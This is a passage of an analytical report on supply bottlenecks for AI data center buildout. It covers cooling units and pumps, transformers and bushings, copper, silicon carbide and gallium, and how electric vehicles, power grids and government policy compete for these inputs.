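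Reports from 2026 disagree about how much this helped. Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle*, written by an employee of the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, describes CDU production as "constrained across every major vendor" early in the year but gives no lead time for CDUs. Later in the year, the research firm Dell'Oro still reported "record order backlogs" for data center equipment as a whole, according to Carroll, editor of the trade publication Converge Digest. But a backlog grows whenever new orders exceed deliveries, even if every delivery arrives when the customer wanted it.

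The nearest figures for lead times cover other cooling equipment. Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026) gives lead times of about 20–43 weeks for chillers, air handlers and cooling towers, with modest improvement into 2026, and more than 100 weeks for large generators. CDUs are probably most similar to another of Linesight's categories, factory-assembled cooling modules. Lead times for these modules in the United States and Canada rose from about 32 weeks in 2024 to 38 in 2025 and have stayed there. Linesight expects their prices to rise 18% between early 2024 and the end of 2026, compared with 10–12% for ordinary cooling equipment.

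If CDUs also take about 38 weeks, most builders can order them when construction starts and still have them in time. In Linesight's survey, more than 80% of suppliers of slow-to-deliver equipment are investing in new or larger factories, and the firm expects delays to ease somewhat in late 2026 and 2027.

New products are making it less risky to order cooling equipment early. In October 2026, Trane opened advance orders for a coolant distribution unit (CDU) that works with several makers' chips. It is meant for operators who have to choose their cooling before their computers (Lagonsin, 2026, *Trane launches LiquidStack CDU 2.X for AI data centres*).

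Builders still complain more about power than about pumps and coolant distribution units. A Dell'Oro research director quoted by Business Journal Daily called access to power "still the defining challenge for the buildout" and ranked permits and local opposition next.

### What the market forecasts measure

MarketsandMarkets expects sales of CDU pumps to grow from $0.34 billion in 2026 to $1.84 billion in 2032, or almost 33% a year. Because sales depend on supply, the forecast assumes that manufacturers will expand enough to meet demand, and it could be used equally well as evidence that there will be no shortage.

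Pumps are a small part of the cost of AI capacity. If builders add 8–22 gigawatts in 2026 and buy all the pumps in the forecast, they will spend $15,000–43,000 per megawatt on pumps, at most 0.1% of the $44 million that a megawatt costs.

Market estimates differ too much to support many further conclusions. MarketPublishers' *Global CDU for AI Server Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* puts 2025 sales at about 6,180 units at an average of $29,000 each, or $179 million. That is less than the $250 million MarketsandMarkets gives for the pumps alone in the same year. A second MarketPublishers report, which covers CDUs of all kinds, puts sales at 88,000 units at $15,000 each, or $1.3 billion. The first count probably covers only a narrow class of equipment, while the second includes many small units that fit inside a rack.

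Forecasts for the whole liquid cooling market are closer together. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026) forecasts nearly $7 billion in 2029, while MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market* implies about $9.3 billion that year if its growth rate is steady.

Better evidence of a shortage would include how many CDUs of each size factories can make each year and how close to capacity they are running. Quoted lead times would show whether waits were growing, and delivery records would show whether CDUs arrived on time. The most direct evidence would be a count of data halls that have power and chips but no cooling. Manufacturers and builders have most of these figures but rarely publish them.

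### Ways around a shortage

Builders can replace many small CDUs with a few large ones. The Polish company DCX has a unit that can remove 8.15 megawatts of heat, enough for a data hall. Data Center Frontier's *From Row-Level CDUs to Facility-Scale Cooling* reports that DCX's first hall-sized units were running in Europe and the United States in January 2026. CSI Designs' *Coolant Distribution (2-24 MW) CDU* lists even larger ones. Working pumps in a large unit can share a spare, so the site needs fewer pumps in total, but a fault in the shared pipes can affect many more racks.

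Large units also make it easier to use general industrial pumps, because such units usually stand outside the computer hall, where there is more space and a leak does less damage. Trane Technologies (2026) sells a CDU in 2.5-megawatt modules, up to a total of 10 megawatts, each with two end-suction pumps of a type common in buildings and factories. Builders who prefer sealless pumps can also buy them from industrial ranges. Sundyne's *Industry-Leading Reliability for Data Center Cooling* advertises magnetic-drive pumps that follow general American and international standards.

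Letting the coolant warm up more reduces the flow needed per kilowatt, without any new equipment. According to Trane, the one-megawatt CDU can remove 1,350 kilowatts at the same flow if the temperature rise is 13°C. (Scaling up its 10°C figure gives 1,305, so two digits may be swapped.) Google's Deschutes design uses a larger rise. Nidec's *Coolant Distribution Unit*, which describes a version of that design, gives a flow of 0.945 liters a minute per kilowatt. This implies a rise of about 15°C and a third less flow than at 10°C.

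Chip temperature sets the limit. Coolant that enters at 45°C and warms by 15°C leaves at 60°C, so the last components it passes get less cooling. Operators can supply colder water, but then they may need chillers. Cold plates with finer channels also help, but they need more pressure, which probably explains why Google needs such powerful pumps.

Two-phase cooling reduces the flow much more, because the coolant boils in the cold plate. A typical refrigerant absorbs roughly 150–200 kilojoules per kilogram when it boils, while water absorbs 42 when it warms by 10°C, so the mass flow could fall by about three-quarters. But a two-phase system needs different CDUs, cold plates and seals, which manufacturers would have to produce in quantity and customers would have to test. Dell'Oro expects single-phase cooling, in which the coolant stays liquid, to remain dominant. Two-phase cooling is therefore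 unlikely to relieve a shortage before 2030.

Standard designs may help sooner. Google has shared its Deschutes CDU design through the Open Compute Project, where companies publish hardware designs, partly to get CDUs with short lead times. Nidec and Boyd (2025) both build it. A customer who has approved the design still has to check each manufacturer's version, but that should take less work than testing an unfamiliar CDU.

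### Pumps in vehicles and grid equipment

Some data center pumps come from vehicle designs. Concentric's *Advanced Cooling Solutions for Data Centre Applications* (2025) describes a sealless pump that a cooling company already uses. The pump works in air as cold as −40°C and can communicate through J1939, a standard for trucks and heavy machinery, though data halls need neither feature. Concentric's *200W Electric Water Pumps* describes a similar sealless range for electric vehicle batteries, and its *Cooling solutions for energy storage systems* describes the same kind of pump for grid batteries.

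The German manufacturer Rheinmetall will make the same coolant pump, the CWA2000, for fuel cell vehicles and stationary power plants from 2027, according to its *Order for high voltage coolant pumps for fuel cell vehicles* (2025). Rheinmetall doesn't mention data centers.

Most of these pumps are much smaller than the ones in a large CDU. Rheinmetall's *Major order for electric coolant pumps* (2024) gives a power range of 50 to 2,000 watts.

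| Pump | Maximum or rated power | Flow, liters a minute | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheinmetall electric coolant pumps | 2 kW | not given | Vehicles |
| Concentric 600-watt pump | 0.6 kW | 100 | Vehicle batteries and electronics |
| Concentric data center pump | 1 kW | 130 | Data center cooling |
| Gates ThermalPro | 2.5 kW | about 400 | Data center cooling |
| Trane one-megawatt CDU | 11 kW for each of two pumps | 1,500 for the whole unit | Data center cooling |

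A builder would need eleven of Concentric's data center pumps to cool a megawatt with a 10°C rise in coolant temperature. These small pumps suit CDUs that fit inside a rack, and they may compete with vehicle pumps for the same production lines. Even if builders used them everywhere, with one spare for each working pump, cooling another 22 gigawatts each year would take about 480,000 pumps a year. Concentric alone sells more than 10 million pumps of all kinds a year. Its first data center order was worth 63 million Swedish kronor a year, about 1.4% of its revenue, so it could move workers and machines from its large vehicle business.

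No published source shows that cars or grid equipment use the same models of 11-kilowatt pump as large CDUs. Other buyers of pumps this size are more likely to be water utilities, factories and owners of large buildings.

Large and small pumps may still need the same magnets. Many efficient pump motors use neodymium magnets, as do most electric cars, and China makes most of these magnets. In June 2025, according to MarketsandMarkets, the American manufacturer Moog agreed to work with USA Rare Earth on domestic magnets for data center pumps. An electric car's motor contains roughly one to two kilograms of magnet, and an 11-kilowatt pump should need no more than that, so 55,000 pumps a year would use no more magnet material than 55,000 cars. Carmakers sell well over 15 million electric cars a year. Ordinary growth in car sales therefore shouldn't leave pump makers short of magnets, but a Chinese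 export ban could stop a pump factory outside China.

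## How competition with electric vehicles and power grids divides scarce supply

AI companies can outbid carmakers and utilities for almost any part that all three need, but the highest bidder doesn't always get the part first. Manufacturers have often promised their output to earlier customers, and a new supplier's parts must pass tests before anyone can use them. Carmakers take little supply from data centers at the moment, because disappointing electric car sales left silicon carbide factories with spare capacity. Competition with utilities is more harmful, because a data center company that outbids its own utility for a transformer may then wait longer for power.

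### How sellers share out scarce parts

Refined copper is the easiest of these inputs to buy at short notice. It trades on public exchanges, its plates are interchangeable, and a buyer who pays the current price can usually get delivery within weeks. Many large users have annual contracts, but the contract price normally follows the exchange price, so they also pay more in a shortage.

Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so buyers compete for places on the production schedule. Developers often pay large premiums or buy slots well in advance, sometimes without a specific project, according to Michael Novev, a consultant at the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell quoted in Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026). The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that some utilities do the same. Analysts it cites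 warn that buyers may be booking capacity with several suppliers at once, so the queue may be shorter than it looks.

A company that arrives late with plenty of money can buy a production slot from someone who reserved it without a project. Buying a half-finished transformer is harder because it was designed for a particular substation and may have the wrong voltage for another. Standard designs would make these purchases easier. In *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* (McDonnell, 2026), Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer manufacturer, says technology companies are more willing to accept standard designs.

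Paying in advance helps fund a new factory, which a higher bid for an existing transformer can't do. Hitachi Energy adds capacity only when customers commit to using it, as the German utility E.ON did in a $700 million deal. Schierenbeck said that customers who still buy one order at a time would have to be "lucky to get a slot". Edmonds (2026) writes in *I help manage one of the world's most constrained supply chains* that Hitachi Energy also wants customers to order before they finish their designs. Edmonds runs the company's North American transformer supply chain, so the advice suits the company's own planning. A hyperscaler that builds dozens of similar sites can follow it much more easily than a small utility can.

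The largest buyers also reserve parts several steps up the supply chain. Meta has signed a capacity agreement with Trench, a German company that makes bushings, the insulated connections that carry high-voltage conductors through a transformer's metal case. Transformer makers have signed similar agreements with Trench. Bushings can take up to two years to arrive, according to Power Magazine's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*. A smaller data center company could therefore reserve a slot at a transformer factory and still wait because the factory has no bushings.

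Spending more money shortens testing less than any other part of the wait. Trench built its first American bushing factory in just over 15 months and opened it in July 2026, but it will not ship bushings for the highest grid voltage, 765,000 volts, until early 2028. Trench's chief executive, Bahadir Basdere, said that demand is growing faster than the industry can qualify new capacity. The need for approval also keeps power supply makers from using Wolfspeed's idle factory.

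"Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium," Yury Dvorkin, who studies power systems at Johns Hopkins University, told Tuddenham (2026) in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. That is probably right for production slots that manufacturers have yet to sell, but most of those slots come too late for a site due to open in 2027.

### Electric vehicles as rivals and suppliers

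Carmakers buy more silicon carbide than anyone else, and Yole expects this to continue through 2031. By then about half of the battery-electric cars shipped should run on 800 volts, according to Compound Semiconductor, and these cars need considerably more silicon carbide than earlier models.

Growth in electric car sales has slowed. Sales rose 20% in 2025 to more than 20 million, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 they rose only 5%, to 17.5 million, according to figures from the research firm Benchmark in AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026). If November and December each match October's 2.09 million, the 2026 total will be about 21.7 million. The IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026) forecast 23 million, although the IEA and Benchmark may count differently.

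In October, electric vehicle sales fell 12% in China from a year earlier but rose 36% in Europe. European carmakers buy many of their power chips from Infineon and STMicroelectronics, which also supply Western makers of data center equipment. The pressure on the two chipmakers may therefore be greater than the 5% growth in world sales suggests. But some of the cars sold in Europe come from China and may contain Chinese chips.

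Data centers can also use capacity that was built for electric cars. Golden describes how Wolfspeed committed billions of dollars to new factories during the electric car boom. Car demand then slowed, and Chinese competitors drove wafer prices down by about 30% in 2024. Wolfspeed entered bankruptcy with about $6.5 billion of debt and emerged 91 days later with $4.6 billion less. Its lenders and shareholders took the loss, and the factories remain available to data center customers.

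A strong recovery in car sales could use up the industry's spare capacity in about three years. This could happen if sales grew by 20% a year instead of 5%, starting from 21.7 million in 2026, a third of the additional cars ran on 800 volts, and each of those contained $300 of silicon carbide devices. The last two figures are plausible assumptions.

- Sales in 2029 at 5% growth: 25.1 million
- Sales in 2029 at 20% growth: 37.5 million
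- Additional 800-volt cars: 12.4 million ÷ 3 = 4.1 million
- Additional silicon carbide: 4.1 million × $300 = $1.2 billion a year

That is slightly more than the roughly $1.1 billion of usable spare capacity that device factories had in 2025. Yole's forecast already includes a recovery, and manufacturers will add some capacity before then, so this is more a reason for buyers to sign contracts early than a prediction of a shortage.

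Electric car sales can also recover quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, they surged in Europe, Australia, South Korea and elsewhere as the war in the Middle East made fuel prices volatile, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). Weaker sales in China and the United States offset the increase. If those two markets had also been growing, silicon carbide makers would have had far too little warning to build a factory in time.

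The same recovery would noticeably increase copper demand. According to Yergin and colleagues, an electric car contains about 47 kilograms more copper than a conventional one. If 12.4 million more buyers chose electric cars over conventional ones in 2029, copper demand would rise by about 590,000 tonnes, almost exactly what 20 gigawatts of data centers would use. Forecasts already include much of this increase. Wood Mackenzie expects electric vehicles' copper use to grow by 10% a year, from 1.7 million tonnes to 4.3 million in 2035.

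Google chose 400 volts for its new racks so that it could share suppliers with carmakers, which its engineers said would bring economies of scale, more efficient manufacturing and better quality. Bontigui and colleagues point out that 400 volts suits not only the switches but also the capacitors, connectors and fuses that factories already make for electric cars. A data center company that designed its own voltage would face no rival buyers for these parts, but it would also have no large factories already making them.

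The growth of 800-volt cars should also help Nvidia's two-wire system, which needs parts with higher ratings, because more cars mean more factories for 1,200-volt devices, as long as manufacturers build the factories before the demand arrives. Carmakers and data centers compete for a fixed output in the short run, but carmakers pay for much of the capacity over several years.

### How grid shortages reach data centers

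Power grids compete with data centers for copper more than electric vehicles do. *Grid investment emerging as biggest driver of future copper demand, says analyst* (Webb, 2026) reports that Charles Cooper, Wood Mackenzie's head of copper research, expects grid investment to become the most important driver of copper demand over the coming decades. Some of that investment serves data centers, so grid demand and data center demand partly overlap.

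The multiples in Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre metals demand isn't an asset story* (2026) imply that the grid accounts for a third to a half of all the metal a data center requires, on site and off. Much of the grid's share is aluminum in overhead lines. For copper alone, Yergin and colleagues' figures for 2030 imply that each megawatt of new data centers requires about 25 tonnes in power lines and renewable plants, nearly as much as the 30 tonnes on site.

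A data center company can pay almost any price for its own copper, but the utility buys the copper for the grid. Utilities usually have to justify their spending to a regulator, so they can't bid as freely. If a utility can't get a transformer or a cable, the finished data center waits for power. Bazilian and Baker report in *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* that this has already happened in Silicon Valley, where two new data centers were standing idle because the equipment to supply them with electricity wasn't available.

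Hyperscalers can make this problem worse for themselves. Cooper told the *Financial Times* that they are "outbidding grid suppliers on things like transformer units", according to Tom's Hardware. A transformer at the data center is of little use if the utility lacks one for the substation that feeds the site. But utilities sometimes buy transformers for data centers rather than compete with them. In November 2025, the South Korean manufacturer LS Electric announced a $312 million contract with an American utility for transformers that will serve one large data center, with deliveries from 2027 to 2029.

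Generating power on site avoids the wait for new power lines. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect more than half of the American data center capacity added each year to have its own power supply by 2028. Martucci also finds developers adopting technologies they once considered too unwieldy. But on-site power plants need transformers too, so building them lengthens the wait for transformers. American demand for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's voltage for transmission, grew by 274% between 2019 and 2025, according to Reuters, and some data center developers now buy transformers for their own plants.

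Grids also compete for silicon carbide, though not yet on a large scale. Golden describes converter stations for long-distance direct-current lines, which contain hundreds or thousands of modules, each with its own switches and capacitors. Most of these switches are still silicon but are strong candidates for replacement with silicon carbide. The stations and data center power racks are mostly built by different companies, so a shortage could develop at the chipmakers before either group noticed the other's orders.

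### Whether copper causes the transformer shortage

In a November 2026 study, Dvorkin and Boyu Yao at Johns Hopkins made the strongest recent claim that copper will hold back the grid. They found that American supplies of copper for grid equipment could run short as early as 2027, followed by steel and nickel. Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the resulting equipment shortage. Tuddenham gives the results for three scenarios.

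| Scenario | Transformer shortage by 2030 | Shortage of other grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest growth in electricity demand | none | about 16% |
| High growth | almost 15% | 30% |
| High growth and a trade disruption | about 25% | 36% |

In the last scenario, supplies of materials from unstable trading partners fall by up to 70%. Dvorkin seems to consider the first scenario unlikely. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin says transformers will probably run short by 2030 "even without the most aggressive power demand growth".

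The study is better evidence of an equipment shortage than of a copper shortage. Dvorkin and Yao use supplies of materials to estimate how much equipment manufacturers can build. In such a model, some material always runs out first, and the results can't show whether a lack of factories or workers would have limited production sooner.

The American copper stockpile also makes a shortage in 2027 seem unlikely. If a large transformer uses 0.3 tonnes of copper per megawatt, which is probably more than the biggest units need, a million tonnes would supply more than 3,000 gigawatts of transformers, over twice the country's generating capacity. Some of the metal would go into cables and other equipment instead, and its owners would have to sell it, but transformer makers shouldn't run out of copper soon unless the stockpile moves abroad.

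Copper's higher price explains little of the rise in transformer prices either, which Novev puts at about 80% over five years. Copper averaged roughly $9,300 a tonne in 2021 and cost about $12,000 at the end of November 2026, 29% more. If copper makes up a fifth of a transformer's cost, that increase accounts for about 6 of the 80 percentage points. Even at September's record of $15,000, the increase would account for only 12 points.

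There is a stronger case that electrical steel is a bottleneck, since only one American mill makes the type that large transformers need. But Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reported that the steel's price fell 60–70% while transformers were still expensive. If steel had been the only thing holding back production, transformer makers should have bid its price up, so they were apparently short of something else.

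A lack of factory capacity and skilled workers probably limited the supply of transformers. According to Megaproject, BloombergNEF finds that the specialized machinery for a transformer factory can take two to four years to buy, and that engineers need training to handle custom designs. Hitachi Energy's new factory in Virginia is due to open in 2028. Novev doubts that current expansions will end the American shortage within five years, mainly because demand is still growing. Smaller parts are scarce too, and Trench's main difficulty is a shortage of insulators for its bushings.

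Transformer delays cause only part of the wait for power. Edmonds reports that 44% of data center leaders face utility waits of more than four years, while the average large transformer takes 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. At many of these sites, grid studies, permits, new power lines or other equipment must account for at least a year and a half of the wait. Sites that need the largest transformers are exceptions, because those can take four years on their own.

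Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause adds to the delay. The evidence suggests that factory capacity and labor matter most for transformers, with steel next and copper well behind. More copper would lower the utility's costs slightly but bring few data centers online sooner.

### Tariffs, export controls and priority rules

Governments can change who gets scarce supply without producing any more of it. The American copper tariff did this by drawing metal into the United States. Domestic-content rules do it less obviously. A utility that wants federal infrastructure money has to buy equipment that meets "Buy America" requirements, which Basdere said matter to Trench's utility customers. A privately funded data center can buy from Turkey or South Korea without losing a subsidy, so it has more suppliers to choose from.

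Gallium is the clearest case of a material whose supply depends more on Chinese export permits than on price. China has suspended its ban on most sales to American buyers, but only until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). This suspension lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous one, which makes it hard for buyers to plan. The ban on sales to the American military was never suspended, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

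In *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, Hart and Funaiole found that almost no Chinese gallium reached the United States in the first months after China suspended its ban, because China still requires export licenses and had approved few. They suggest several explanations, including a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, and a wish to help Chinese makers of gallium nitride chips. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, while the price inside China stayed level. New gallium plants outside China won't reach full production before mid-2027.

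Power chips may still get the gallium they need because they use so little. A layer of gallium nitride 5 micrometers thick on a 200-millimeter wafer contains about 0.8 grams of gallium. Even if the process wasted nine-tenths of the metal, each wafer would need only 8 grams, worth about $15 at the record price and far less than the finished wafer. At that rate, one tonne of gallium would be enough for 125,000 wafers.

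Recyclers in Germany, Japan and other countries already recover gallium from chip factory waste and sell it to American buyers. Makers of power chips could outbid most other users for it, although military radar might get priority. Golden's view that gallium can't be bought at any price is therefore too pessimistic for power chips. A complete halt in Chinese exports would be more serious, because the recycled metal originally comes from China too.

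Governments can also decide directly whose orders are filled first. The Pentagon used the Defense Production Act in November 2025 to provide about $30 million for gallium recovery in Louisiana, according to Golden. The same law lets the American government require companies to prioritize certain orders. An administration could use it to give utilities priority for transformers if it was worried about blackouts, or data centers if it was worried about losing an AI race.

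So far, most proposals have aimed to increase production or speed up connections. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, an advisory council to the American government, called for "strong action" to expand transformer manufacturing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since moved to connect data centers faster, but The Next Web points out that a shorter connection queue doesn't produce any transformers. Without more equipment, connecting a data center sooner can delay the connection of a factory or a wind farm.

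### Who pays when data centers win

Households and small businesses bear much of the cost through their electricity bills, because a utility that has to match a data center's bid for a transformer normally recovers the money from its customers. Dvorkin told Trapnell that these customers pay twice, because power plants need transformers too, which makes electricity more expensive to generate as well as to deliver. Trapnell gives no estimate of the increase. Data centers' large electricity purchases also spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales, so the effect on bills depends on how regulators divide those costs.

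Data centers can easily absorb transformer premiums that would strain a utility's budget. If a large transformer costs $50,000 per megawatt, paying double adds about 0.1% to the cost of AI capacity. Small utilities are in the weakest position because they order few transformers and can offer manufacturers little in return for a reserved slot. Owners of wind farms and electric car charging stations need some of the same equipment but can't pass on a large premium as easily.

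Utilities that can't get new transformers have to keep old ones running. Old transformers fail more often and cost more to maintain, and the wait for a replacement has grown from about six months in 2022 to more than two years. Dvorkin therefore expects more frequent and possibly longer power cuts. Dvorkin and Yao recommend sensors that track the load on each transformer, recycling materials from retired units, and standard designs that make transformers interchangeable. All three would help utilities without taking equipment from data centers.

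Outbidding utilities for transformers could also hurt AI companies. Golden considers political backlash one of the most worrying risks to AI development and thinks large blackouts could provoke it. Regulators might then make new data centers wait until the grid had enough equipment for everyone else, leaving the companies with transformers they couldn't use.
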